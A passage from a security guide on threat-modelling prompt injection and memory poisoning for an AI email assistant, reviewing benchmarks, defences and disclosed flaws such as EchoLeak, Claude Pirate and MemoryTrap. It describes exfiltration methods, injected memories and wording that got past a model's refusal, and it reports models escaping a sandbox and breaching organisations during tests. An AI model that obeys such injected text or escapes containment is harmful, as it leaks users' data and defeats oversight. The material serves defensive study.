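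InjecAgent, published in 2024, combines 17 ordinary user requests with 62 attacker goals to make 1,054 cases. The benchmark supplies a prepared conversation in which the model has already called a tool and received a result with an instruction hidden in it. It then checks whether the model makes the tool call the attacker wants. In the data-stealing cases, the attack succeeds only if the model fetches the private data and then sends it out. The tools don't actually run, which makes the test inexpensive to run and repeatable, but the model never has to carry out a whole task.

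AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) tests agents in simulated environments for office work, Slack messages, travel and banking. It pairs each of its 97 user tasks with the attacker goals for that task's environment, giving 629 security cases. The agent calls tools that change a mailbox or bank account, for example, and ordinary code then checks the final state. The benchmark measures how many user tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes under attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. All three measures are needed because an agent that refused to do anything would have a perfect security score. A weak model may also look safe because it can't complete the attacker's task.

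### Injection rates in system cards

Developers report their own tests in system cards, and attack success rates depend heavily on the number of attempts. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, published in February 2026, Anthropic tested the model operating a computer through its screen with extended thinking on. Without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6 per cent of scenarios without the safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. In a coding environment tested for the same card, none of the 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards.

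The company should therefore look for a test that resembles its own application. A rate of zero for coding is weak evidence about an assistant that reads email, and an attacker can easily send the company 200 emails. Anthropic has since released several newer models, so these rates shouldn't go into a threat model for an assistant that runs on one of them, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

Figures from different developers are rarely comparable. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2, from December 2025, reported how well the model resisted known attacks on connectors and function calls, whereas Anthropic's computer-use test let the attacker adapt. A model can do very well against a fixed list of attacks, especially if its developer has trained it on similar ones, and still fail against a new attack. Developers also differ in which safeguards they switch on, how many attempts they allow and what they count as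 a successful attack, which may be any call to the attacker's tool or only a completed theft.

Testing models on the same benchmark removes some of these differences. In November 2025 Anthropic published results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, which used the same set of strong attacks on models from several developers. For Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking, the attack success rate was 4.7 per cent after one attempt, 33.6 per cent after 10 and 63.0 per cent after 100. For GPT-5.1 with thinking, it was 12.6 per cent after one attempt and 87.8 per cent after 100. These rates are useful for comparing the models, but neither model was safe from an attacker who could make many attempts.

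### Attackers who adapt

Defences also tend to look better in the papers that introduce them than in later tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and human testers, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

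The defences included special prompts, extra training and filters, so the problem isn't limited to one technique. Testing with a fixed set of attacks shows whether a defence stops those attacks, but not what happens once an attacker knows the defence is there, which is normal for a product that anyone can rent and study. Such defences may still be worth having because they stop careless attackers and make attacks harder for others, but the threat model should also include a control that works after the model has been misled.

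### Keeping three capabilities apart

In June 2025 Simon Willison argued that an agent becomes dangerous when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside, a combination he called the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can use the untrusted content to instruct the agent to send the private data out. A control that removes any one of the three conditions prevents this theft, however the attacker words the instruction.

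The rule is attractive for threat modelling because an analyst can apply it to a list of tools without estimating an attack success rate. The analyst still has to look carefully for outside channels. A web request can carry data in its address, and the courier's tracking request can carry data in a free-text field if it has one. MCP annotations are of limited help because the existing hint for tools that deal with the outside world doesn't separate reading from sending. A proposal from early 2026 would add a separate hint for tools that can send data out.

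Meta published a broader version in October 2025, the "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it changes state or communicates externally

If a task needs all three properties, the agent should be supervised through human approval or another reliable check. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as deleting files or placing orders. Two properties can still be enough for harm. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can cancel orders might do a lot of damage without seeing any private data.

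Starting a new session doesn't necessarily reset the count either. If the assistant saves a note based on a stranger's email, a later session that loads the note contains untrusted input from the start.

The main objection is that useful agents need all three capabilities. The example assistant can't answer a complaint about a late delivery without reading the customer's email, looking up the order and sending a reply. Requiring human approval would let it do all three, but people who approve dozens of routine messages a day soon stop reading them closely. The objection is strong against a rule that treats each capability as either present or absent, but weaker if the company narrows the capabilities, as under Willison and Bista's rule that a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose text it reads. The assistant would still have all three, but a successful injection could disclose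 little more than the customer's own data to the customer.

### Separating the plan from the data

Some researchers have tried to build this kind of restriction into the agent's architecture. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, one model plans the task and another reads the untrusted text. For the late delivery, it would work like this:

1. The planning model sees the staff member's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the order number, looks up the order and sends a reply.
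2. A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may receive it.
3. When the program needs the order number, a second model reads the email and returns it. This model has no tools.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the recorded origins against the company's security policies and blocks the call or asks for approval if it breaks one.

An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never reads the email. It can still corrupt a value, for example by leading the second model to return another customer's order number, which would make the lookup fetch the wrong record. The company needs a policy that allows a record to be sent only to the address stored in it.

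On AgentDojo, CaMeL solved 77 per cent of tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without the defence. It also used nearly three times as many tokens in the median case. The tasks that the agent can no longer solve with the defence tend to be those it can't plan in advance, such as a request to do whatever the latest email asks. An attacker wants to exploit that same behaviour, so some of the loss may be unavoidable.

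The guarantee covers only what the policies cover. CaMeL doesn't stop a deceptive email from producing a misleading summary, and somebody has to write the policies and update them as tools change. This could be a lot of work for a general assistant with hundreds of tools. The example company has a handful of tools and a few kinds of request, so it could probably write policies for outgoing email and parcel tracking without adopting the whole system.

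## Experiments on persistent memory

The checks on tool calls described so far apply to the session in which the model reads a stranger's email. If the assistant saves a note about that email, the stranger's text can affect a later session that contains no email.

### Writing, storing, retrieving and using

Suppose a customer emails to say he has moved. The assistant writes a note, and the application stores it. Weeks later, when an employee asks about the customer, the application retrieves the note and the model uses it in its answer. An attack through memory has to succeed at all four stages, so a defence can stop it at any of them.

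Memory systems differ mainly in what they store and how they retrieve it. With Anthropic's memory tool, the model edits files and chooses which ones to open. In other systems, such as the open-source Mem0, a separate program, often a smaller language model, reads the finished conversation and saves facts from it as short statements.

Many systems, including Mem0, then retrieve memories by similarity. They convert each memory and the new request into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. They return the memories closest to the request, perhaps five or twenty. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT instead gives the model every stored memory.

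Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for comparing memory systems, cover all these designs with two formulas:

M<sub>t</sub> = U(M<sub>t−1</sub>, τ<sub>t</sub>)

c<sub>t</sub> = ρ(M<sub>t−1</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>)

M<sub>t</sub> is the content of memory after session t, and memory starts empty. τ<sub>t</sub> is the record of session t, which contains the user's request, the model's actions, their results and the final reply. U is everything the system does to turn that record into memory, such as extracting facts or merging notes. Before session t begins, ρ uses the user's new request, x<sub>t</sub>, to search the memory left by the previous session. It returns c<sub>t</sub>, the text the model receives with the request.

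If a stranger's email is part of τ<sub>1</sub>, some of it can enter M<sub>1</sub>, and from there c<sub>2</sub> or any later c. An attacker who sent the email doesn't need to take part in the later sessions or know when they happen.

A threat model therefore can't treat each session separately. If the assistant sends a record to the wrong address in May, the log for that session may contain nothing suspicious because the email that caused the error arrived in March. One successful write to memory can also affect many tasks.

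### What happens after a successful write

Pulipaka and colleagues gave six models documents containing a hidden instruction to save a false memory about the user. The attacker controlled only the document and could not see the memory store. An automated search had produced a reusable wording for the instruction. Of the 700 false memories tested, 500 were about preferences and beliefs, such as a liking for a brand, and 200 were about actions, such as where to upload files.

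The researchers then placed false memories among harmless ones and started new sessions without the document. Half of the new requests were related to the false memory. The table gives the results for preferences and beliefs when the requests were related. Each model decided what to save, but a separate model selected which memories to retrieve.

| Model | Written (%) | Retrieved (%) | Used once retrieved (%) |
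|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 94 | 42 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 92 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 91 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 90 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 91 | 78 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 95 | 85 |

For GPT-5.5, multiplying the three rates gives 0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50. The model almost always saved the false memory, but the attack would change only about half of the later conversations on the subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro saved slightly fewer false memories, but the same calculation gives about 0.78. These products are approximate because the researchers measured the stages separately. The researchers' own combined rates for the six models ranged from 41.0 to 73.9 per cent.

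When requests were unrelated to the false memory, the combined rate was at most 1 per cent. The system retrieved it only 3 to 8 per cent of the time, and the models then mostly ignored it. The write rate therefore overstates the risk most for memories about rare topics. In the example company, a false note about how to send customer records would be far more dangerous than one about office furniture.

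The models saved false memories about actions less often, at rates from 6.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97.0 per cent for GPT-5.4. But with related requests, they acted on a retrieved memory in 60 to 89 per cent of cases. Sonnet 4.6 was at the bottom of that range, but its combined rate was the lowest of the six mainly because it seldom saved the memory. A company that relies on the model seldom saving false memories has little protection if one enters the memory store another way, such as through another program.

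The rates also depend on the application around the model. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers presented the document and the memory tool in the style of Claude or Gemini. The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three real chat products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi saved it in 22. The researchers had chosen these attacks from ones that had already succeeded, so the test shows that such attacks carry over to real products, but not how often a new one would work.

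### How the memory system affects the outcome

Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems on 155 sequences built from AgentDojo, each 3 to 60 tasks long. They added a malicious instruction to one tool result, usually in the first session, and let the agent continue its ordinary work. The figures below are for GPT-5.6 Luna on sequences from a single domain, such as banking. An automated process had adapted the instruction to each memory system.

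| Memory system | What it returns to the model | Runs where the attack was stored (%) | Later tasks where it was retrieved (%) | Later tasks where it was carried out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 97.9 | 93.4 | 44.0 |
| Graphiti | Facts about how things are related | 100.0 | 30.6 | 9.3 |
| Letta | A section that is always visible, plus search results | 95.7 | 72.2 | 46.3 |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 77.4 | 71.7 | 21.0 |
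| Memora | Facts, plus the original sessions linked to them | 98.9 | 92.8 | 29.8 |

Graphiti stored the attack in every run but returned it in fewer than a third of later tasks. It keeps the full text of each session, but its search returns only short facts, which often omit the malicious instruction. Mem0 lost more attacks at the writing stage, probably because reducing the session to facts removed the instruction. In Memora, a search that matches a harmless fact can return the whole session the fact came from, including a malicious instruction that the search didn't match.

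A model doesn't always carry out an attack that its memory system returns. Letta supplied the malicious text to GLM-5.3 Flash in all later tasks, but the model acted on it in only 15.1 per cent of them.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, using the same model and 3,240 test cases. Hermes puts its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Hermes stored 66.7 per cent of the attacks and OpenClaw stored 34.3 per cent. Of the attacks each agent stored, 64.7 per cent later changed Hermes's behaviour and 17.4 per cent changed OpenClaw's. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 43 per cent against Hermes and 5 per cent against OpenClaw.

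Automatic loading probably explains much of the difference in later behaviour, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because Hermes also has looser rules about what to save and moves conversation history into memory sooner. False information that looked like a legitimate policy entered Hermes's memory in 64.5 per cent of cases and OpenClaw's in 8.3 per cent. Anthropic's memory tool is arguably between the two, since the model has to open the files itself but the API includes an instruction to check the directory first.

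When a separate program writes the memories, the model it uses also affects how often it saves false ones. In Pulipaka and colleagues' experiment, this program saw only the user's request and the assistant's reply, but it still saved false memories when the reply repeated them. Given the same conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the false memory in 24.3 per cent of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 63.8 per cent.

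The researchers conclude that the choice of model that writes the memories matters more than the choice of assistant. Their table doesn't fully support this, because conversations with Sonnet 4.6 produced the fewest false memories whichever model wrote them. A company that buys a memory service should find out which model writes the memories and whether the vendor can change it without notice.

### Copies and crowded stores

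A poisoned memory can create others. When the agent retrieves a malicious instruction and follows it, the action becomes part of the session record, which the memory system saves as a new memory. Yang and colleagues distinguished the original entries from these copies. With the adapted attacks, about 63 per cent of A-MEM's retrievals of malicious content included at least one copy, compared with between 37 and 54 per cent for the other systems. If the company deletes only the original entry, the attack may well continue.

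A large store of harmless memories weakens the attack, because more entries compete for retrieval. When Yang and colleagues first loaded about 48 ordinary conversations into memory, Letta's retrieval rate in sequences with mixed tasks fell from 55.7 to 7.9 per cent, and its agent never carried out the attack. Memora's agent still did so in 5.3 per cent of later tasks, and 45.2 per cent of the runs contained at least one successful attack. The rate for whole runs is more relevant to a company worried about a single leaked record.

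Pulipaka and colleagues, by contrast, found that existing memories had no consistent effect on the write rate. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the share of attacks stored hardly changed either. The protection from existing memories comes at retrieval, and an attacker can reduce it by wording the false memory to resemble requests users are likely to make.

### Attacks that look like ordinary facts

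In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested an attack very similar to the one facing the example assistant. Their agents handled email and calendars, and an outsider could send them messages. One message claimed that a colleague's email address had changed. When the user later asked the agent to write to that colleague, the agent sent the email to the attacker.

The researchers ran 16 scenarios on five memory systems with four models, after filling each memory with events from a simulated working week. The agents stored about 98 per cent of the attacks, and the attacks later changed the agents' behaviour about 60 per cent of the time on average.

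Filters for prompt injection often miss memory attacks that contain no suspicious instruction. Torres and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 mini to look for injection in two versions of their attacks. It detected 85 per cent of those that gave orders but only 6 per cent of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. Dash and colleagues used the same method with a larger model and found a smaller gap. The model detected 84.4 per cent of the attacks with telltale patterns and 42.5 per cent of those without. Adapting the filters to memory attacks brought little improvement overall.

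Memories can also be harmful in combination when no single one is. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and three memory designs on 1,227 cases. Some attacks used one false record, some were spread over several plausible records, and some had no effect until a particular task came up. In the example, an attack spread over several records might use one email to mention that a customer has two addresses, another to say that he prefers the newer one, and a third to give the newer address.

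Without defences, the attacks succeeded in 62.6 per cent of cases on average. A consistency check before each write reduced the success rate of single-record attacks from 45.4 to 4.8 per cent. It was less effective against attacks spread over several records, where the rate fell from 51.7 to 22.5 per cent, and attacks that waited for a particular task, where it fell from 76.7 to 27.8 per cent. The check examines a record before anyone knows which other memories the system will retrieve with it, or for what purpose.

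### What defences cost in usefulness

Some defences had little effect on ordinary work. Gao and colleagues combined a check before writing to memory, a filter for unusual memories and a preference for reliable sources at retrieval. This combination cut attack success to 10.7 per cent and lowered accuracy on clean tasks only from 94.4 to 93.8 per cent. A filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability reduced clean accuracy to 61.3 per cent, and 58.6 per cent of attacks still succeeded.

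False alarms are another problem. In Dash and colleagues' tests, the filter DataFilter detected 23 per cent of attacks but flagged 53 per cent of harmless inputs. An assistant that used it to screen what it saves to memory would fail to save much of the information it needed.

Torres and colleagues built a defence called AM-Sentry, which screens memories before storing them and again after retrieving them. In its middle setting, a language model scores each proposed memory between 0 and 1 on four points, and ordinary code then calculates:

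usefulness = 0.6 × future use + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The code accepts a memory if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. Vulnerability is the type score multiplied by (1 − the origin score). The type score is 1.0 for an instruction and 0.1 for contact details, and the origin score is 0.5 for a client's email and 0 for an unknown source. A change of address from an unknown source has a vulnerability of 0.1 × (1 − 0) = 0.1, so the code can never reject it as dangerous. An instruction in a client's email has a vulnerability of 1.0 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, which is also below the threshold. With these thresholds, at least 70 per cent of the attacks got through on GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

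The strictest setting uses a seven-point checklist and has a second model check whether the attack has manipulated the first. It let through an average of 15 per cent of attacks with three of the models, but 77 per cent with the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the screen at retrieval reduced successful attacks to under 12 per cent for those three models and 20 per cent for Llama. Most models' answers then matched a reference less closely, with scores falling by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama's score fell further because it blocked many legitimate memories.

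These results assume an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, but Pulipaka and colleagues also tested attackers who do. An optimised warning in the system prompt reduced the write rate for preferences and beliefs to 6.2 per cent on Kimi K2.6, but an attack adapted to the warning raised it to 64.6 per cent. On GPT-5.5, the adapted attack raised the rate from 1.2 to 15.2 per cent. The models still saved memories when users directly asked them to, so the warning seemed to do little harm to normal use. However, that test doesn't show whether the models stopped saving useful facts from documents.

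### Why the results differ

Most of the differences between the five studies come from what the attacker could do and what the researchers counted.

| Study | Where the attacker can place text | Later request | What the later rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | A document or other content that the user provides | Related or unrelated to the memory | Changed behaviour after retrieval |
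| Dash and colleagues | Outside content, such as web pages and emails | Related | Changed behaviour after a successful write |
| Gao and colleagues | User messages, tool results and messages from other agents | Chosen to reveal the effect | The attacker's intended answer, across all cases |
| Torres and colleagues | Emails and calendar invitations | Chosen to match the attack | Changed behaviour after retrieval |
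| Yang and colleagues | One tool result | Ordinary sequence of tasks | Attack carried out, as a share of all later tasks |

Torres and colleagues' rate of about 60 per cent and Yang and colleagues' rates of at most 5.3 per cent with a crowded store don't really conflict. The 60 per cent applies when a user asks for something the attacker anticipated, while the lower rates include many tasks for which the attack was irrelevant. Identical names for measures can also mislead, because Dash and colleagues use "retrieval success rate" for changed behaviour, while Yang and colleagues use it for retrieval alone.

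The write rates vary for a different reason. Torres and colleagues' agents save almost every message automatically, so a rate of 98 per cent is weak evidence of the model's judgement. In Pulipaka and colleagues' main tests, the model decided what to save. Dash and colleagues used one model, GPT-OSS-120B, and usually labelled the outside text as untrusted, so their rates may differ from those of a working email system.

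The attacker in Torres and colleagues' study is the most realistic for the example company. Gao and colleagues also let the attacker write as the user, which an outsider with only the company's email address can't do. However, attacks through tool results and messages from other agents worked better in their tests. Dash and colleagues exclude shared memory stores, so their figures don't cover the risk of a planted note spreading through a whole customer service team.

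### Settings that correspond to these results

The experiments didn't switch individual providers' memory settings on and off, so they support the following choices only indirectly.

- **Read-only stores:** Stores like those in Anthropic's hosted agent service stop an attack at the writing stage without anyone having to recognise it. The cost is that the assistant learns nothing from the emails it reads.
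- **Scope:** Separate stores limit where a false memory can appear. In Yang and colleagues' mixed sequences, A-MEM's agent carried out the attack in 22.3 per cent of tasks in the targeted domain and 3.5 per cent of the others. A store for each customer, enforced by the application, would prevent a note based on one customer's email from appearing in work for another.
- **Review:** A false address looks just like a real one, so the reviewer needs the source label that Zep recommends. Reviewing notes one at a time may still miss an attack spread over several emails.
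- **Deletion:** The company has to find the copies as well as the original. If the application records which session created each note and which notes that session had read, staff can trace everything that might have come from a bad email.
- **Loading:** Some products insert all memories into every session, while others search for relevant ones. If the documentation doesn't specify this, the company can find out with the same marked-note test as for the memory tool.

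## Vulnerability reports from deployed products

Some of the flaws researchers have found in deployed products depended on behaviour the supplier had documented. An analyst who read the documentation closely could have listed these threats before anyone reported them, although this is much easier to see in hindsight.

The published cases are a selected sample, so they can't show how common such flaws are. Nobody has counted the documented behaviours that never led to a flaw. Many of the best-described cases concern Anthropic, which invites outside researchers to report flaws and publishes an unusual amount about Claude Code. Researchers therefore have more to work with, and the number of cases doesn't show that Anthropic's products are less safe than others.

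### A path check that failed in the supplier's own code

Anthropic's memory tool leaves path checks to the application, but Anthropic also supplies ready-made handlers. The TypeScript handler had a flaw that let the model access neighbouring directories.

According to OSV's advisory for the flaw, *GHSA-5474-4w2j-mq4c* (2026), the code checked whether a requested path began with the memory directory's path, but omitted the slash at the end of that path. If the directory is called `memory`, the check also accepts a neighbouring directory called `memory-old`. Checking for `memory/` would reject the neighbour.

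This would be serious for the example company if it kept a separate memory directory for each customer, named after the customer's number. While working for customer 12, the assistant could read and change the notes on customer 120 or customer 1234.

An attacker would first have to mislead the model through prompt injection. The advisory rates the flaw as medium severity, with 5.4 out of 10 on version 3 of the standard CVSS scale and 6.3 on version 4. Both scores are based on a limited loss of data, but the actual loss depends on what a company keeps in the neighbouring directories. The flaw became public on 31 March 2026. It affected versions from 0.79.0 until Anthropic fixed it in 0.81.0.

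Anthropic had warned about such attacks since at least November 2025. The manual's two main checks cover how a path starts and where it really leads, but a programmer who does either check by comparing characters can make the same mistake. The last safeguard on Anthropic's list is safer because it recommends built-in functions such as Python's `relative_to()`, which compares whole directory names.

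Anthropic didn't improve the instructions after the fix. It kept the same list in April 2026, about a week after the advisory, and a later copy from the company mentions neither the flaw nor the missing separator, so a developer who follows the manual can still repeat the error.

Two other flaws affected Anthropic's ready-made handlers. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34452* (2026) describes a Python version that checked where a path led and then opened the file using the unresolved path. A local attacker who could write to the memory directory could redirect a link after the check but before the file was opened. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Anthropic-Ai/Sdk package* lists a second TypeScript flaw, in which the handler created memory files with the system's default permissions. Other accounts on the same computer could usually read these files. In many container setups they could also change them, so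 an attacker with such an account could plant a memory without prompt injection. None of the four security topics in the manual covers file permissions.

The company should test a supplier's handler as thoroughly as its own. The tests should include a path into a neighbouring directory with a similar name and an attempt to open the memory files from another account.

### A permitted address as a way out

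Claude can write and run code in a sandbox, for example to build a spreadsheet. In 2025 Anthropic's documentation described a default network setting that gave the sandbox access only to package managers, the services programmers use to download software. Anthropic presented this as a balance between functionality and security, and published the list of approved domains, which had Anthropic's own API as its first entry.

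*Claude Pirate*, an October 2025 post on Embrace The Red, explains how a researcher combined that entry with two other features. Anthropic's Files API stores an uploaded file in the account that owns the API key in the request, and Claude could search a user's past conversations. Instructions hidden in a document could therefore make Claude save a past conversation to a file and use the attacker's key to upload it to the attacker's account. Each upload could carry 30 MB and went to an address on the approved list. Claude often refused during testing because the visible key looked suspicious, but the researcher found a version of the instructions that it followed.

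Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that malicious instructions could trick Claude into sending information to third parties, and recommended that users watch Claude and stop it if it did something unexpected. The researcher reported the flaw on 25 October, and Anthropic closed the report an hour later as outside the scope of its programme. By 30 October it had confirmed that such flaws were in scope and that it should not have closed the report.

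In January 2026 the same route worked in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic assistant for office work that runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, credits the security company PromptArmor with the finding. PromptArmor complained that Anthropic had told users to avoid giving Cowork access to sensitive local files while encouraging them to organise their desktops with it.

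Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes the fix for Cowork. A proxy inside the virtual machine now passes requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the session token issued to that machine, so an attacker's key no longer works. Anthropic doesn't mention the same fix for the sandbox in claude.ai.

Anthropic had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but it now suggests treating each entry as permission to use every function available at that address. For the example company, permission to contact the courier's API for parcel tracking might also allow uploads or messages to any other account at the same courier.

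The user documentation has changed less than the software. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*, in a copy from May 2026, describes the package-manager setting in the same words as before and still advises users to watch Claude. It recommends that cautious organisations start with network access off. For the Team plan, one passage lists network access as off by default and another lists it as on for package managers, so an administrator has to check the setting itself. Anthropic also writes that switching network access off removes the risk entirely, but adds in a note that MCP connections can still communicate externally.

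Watching the assistant is weak protection. In Anthropic's usage data for Claude Code, users approved about 93 per cent of its requests for permission. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't mean that users were approving attacks, but Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each request as the number of requests grew.

A permitted address can also be too broad for incoming connections. Suppose the company lets Claude into an internal database by accepting connections from Anthropic's network addresses. Anthropic explains in its setup instructions that its services share one address range and that it doesn't offer dedicated addresses for each organisation. The company therefore can't tell from the address alone whether a request came from its own assistant, so the database still needs a login check.

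### EchoLeak and the browser as an outside channel

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. A threat modeller could identify part of the threat from this advertised purpose alone, because it implies that a stranger's email could enter the same context as confidential files. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral describe how a single crafted email could make Copilot disclose data without any action by the user.

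In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, Willison (2025) explains the basic method, which he had already seen in many other products. The attacker's instructions make the model put private data into the address of a link, and the attacker's server receives the data when someone opens the link. EchoLeak also had to get past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions and its removal of outside links. Nobody had to click anything, because the attack put the data in the address of an image, and browsers load images automatically. The request went out through a Microsoft Teams address that Copilot's security policy already permitted, another case of an approved destination with more functions than its owners had considered.

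Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs, which found the vulnerability, contacted Microsoft in January 2025 and that Microsoft completed the patch in May. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use. Customers didn't have to install anything, but they learned little from the advisory's short description, which mentions "AI command injection" but not which weaknesses Microsoft had repaired.

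If staff at the example company read the assistant's answers in a browser that loads images, the browser can send customer details to outside servers even when the company's code blocks every suspicious email. A list of the assistant's tools wouldn't have revealed this threat, so the data flow diagram should include a flow from the browser to outside servers. The application can close that channel by blocking outside images and showing links as plain text.

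### Project settings that acted too early

Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, found three flaws in Claude Code by studying its configuration documentation and asking what a hostile author could do with each setting. Claude Code reads some settings from a file inside the project, so that everyone who downloads the project works in the same way. Anyone who can change the project can therefore change those settings.

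| Documented feature | What the researchers found | Anthropic's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session | The command ran as soon as the user accepted a general prompt to trust the project, with no separate approval | A clearer warning (August 2025) |
| Settings that approve a project's MCP servers in advance | A server's start-up command ran before the user could read the prompt | No server runs before approval (September 2025) |
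| A setting for the address that receives Claude Code's API requests | Claude Code sent the user's API key to that address before the user answered the prompt | No API requests before the user accepts (December 2025) |

Each feature has a sensible purpose. Hooks, for example, let a team format its code automatically, and advance approval saves each member from setting up the same servers. But code reviewers tend to treat a settings file as background information and check it less carefully than program code.

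Anthropic describes a hook that ran before the trust prompt appeared, whereas Donenfeld and Vanunu saw theirs run after they had accepted the prompt. Anthropic may have been referring to a different report. A test should cover both cases, because a tester who looks only for commands that run before the prompt would miss a command that runs after the prompt is accepted but was not shown in it.

Anthropic's documentation stated that users could download files created by Claude's tools, but not files they had uploaded. The researchers asked Claude to copy an uploaded file and then downloaded the copy. An attacker with one developer's stolen API key could therefore read files that colleagues had uploaded to the same workspace. Donenfeld and Vanunu think Anthropic never intended the restriction as a security boundary, which is probably right, but an analyst could easily have recorded it as one.

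### Memory in real products

In 2024, Johann Rehberger, the researcher behind Embrace The Red, showed that untrusted content could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made the Mac app send later conversations to his server. OpenAI closed the route the app used to send data out, but outside content could still influence what ChatGPT saved, and Pulipaka and colleagues were able to plant false memories in 2026.

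Cisco found a related weakness in Claude Code, later named MemoryTrap. The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt, which the model treats as authoritative. The researchers exploited this through npm, a tool for installing JavaScript software, which lets packages run commands during installation. After the user asked Claude to set up a project and approved the installation it proposed, the package rewrote the memory files of every project on the computer. It also changed other settings so that the planted text would return even if the user had switched automatic memory off.

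When the researchers asked the affected assistant where to store an API key, it recommended a source file shared by the whole team and gave no warning.

In version 2.1.50, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a Cisco researcher calls this the right fix for the attack path the team had found, but worries that other products may still treat their stored context as trusted in the same way.

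Anthropic also told Cisco that it considers the computer's user fully trusted, along with any script that runs under the user's account, and that users are responsible for checking the software they install. This is reasonable, since a malicious script with those privileges could do serious damage without touching Claude's memory. But by tampering with memory, an attacker can make Claude keep giving bad advice after the user has deleted the project, in sessions where no malicious program is running. Anthropic's position belongs in the threat model as a documented assumption, because it also covers any other program that runs under the same account as the assistant.

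Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) describes MemoryTrap as an attack that can spread to other users and to subagents, the helper agents that an assistant starts for part of a task. Cisco's own report demonstrates only persistence across one user's projects and sessions, and mentions effects on colleagues as a possible consequence.

The attempts to influence assistants' memory that Microsoft (2026) found came from ordinary businesses. Most major assistants accept links that open a conversation with a prompt already filled in. Websites put such links behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". The prompt asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

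Over 60 days, Microsoft examined links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, including a security vendor. Freely available tools generate the buttons, so a company needs no expertise to add one. A website with a comment section creates a further risk, because an assistant that treats the site as a trusted source may treat strangers' comments there the same way.

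Microsoft counted attempts and doesn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instruction. It notes that the results varied between assistants and over time. In several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier.

Microsoft's protections include filtering prompts, separating user instructions from outside content, and letting users inspect and delete saved memories. The separation may not help much here, because the text from the link arrives as the user's own prompt. Anthropic had the same problem in an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine instructions with a request to send out login details, and Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access could have stopped this, since the request appeared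 to come from the user.

An assistant can reduce the risk by showing the pre-filled text, waiting for the user to send it, and asking for confirmation before it saves anything from such a prompt. Microsoft advises security teams to search for links that lead to assistants and contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". The example company could make its own assistant ignore prompts in links.

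### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had attacked real organisations during security tests. OpenAI found that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of the month that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April. The testers had assumed that the environments were isolated without checking well enough, and no outside attacker had to plant an instruction. Anthropic had already reported publicly, in its May account of containment, that Claude models had escaped a sandbox to complete a task. A threat model that considers only hostile outsiders would miss such incidents. Before each test, someone should try to reach an outside address from inside the environment,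 and the network itself should block the attempt.

### Documented behaviour that is easy to overlook

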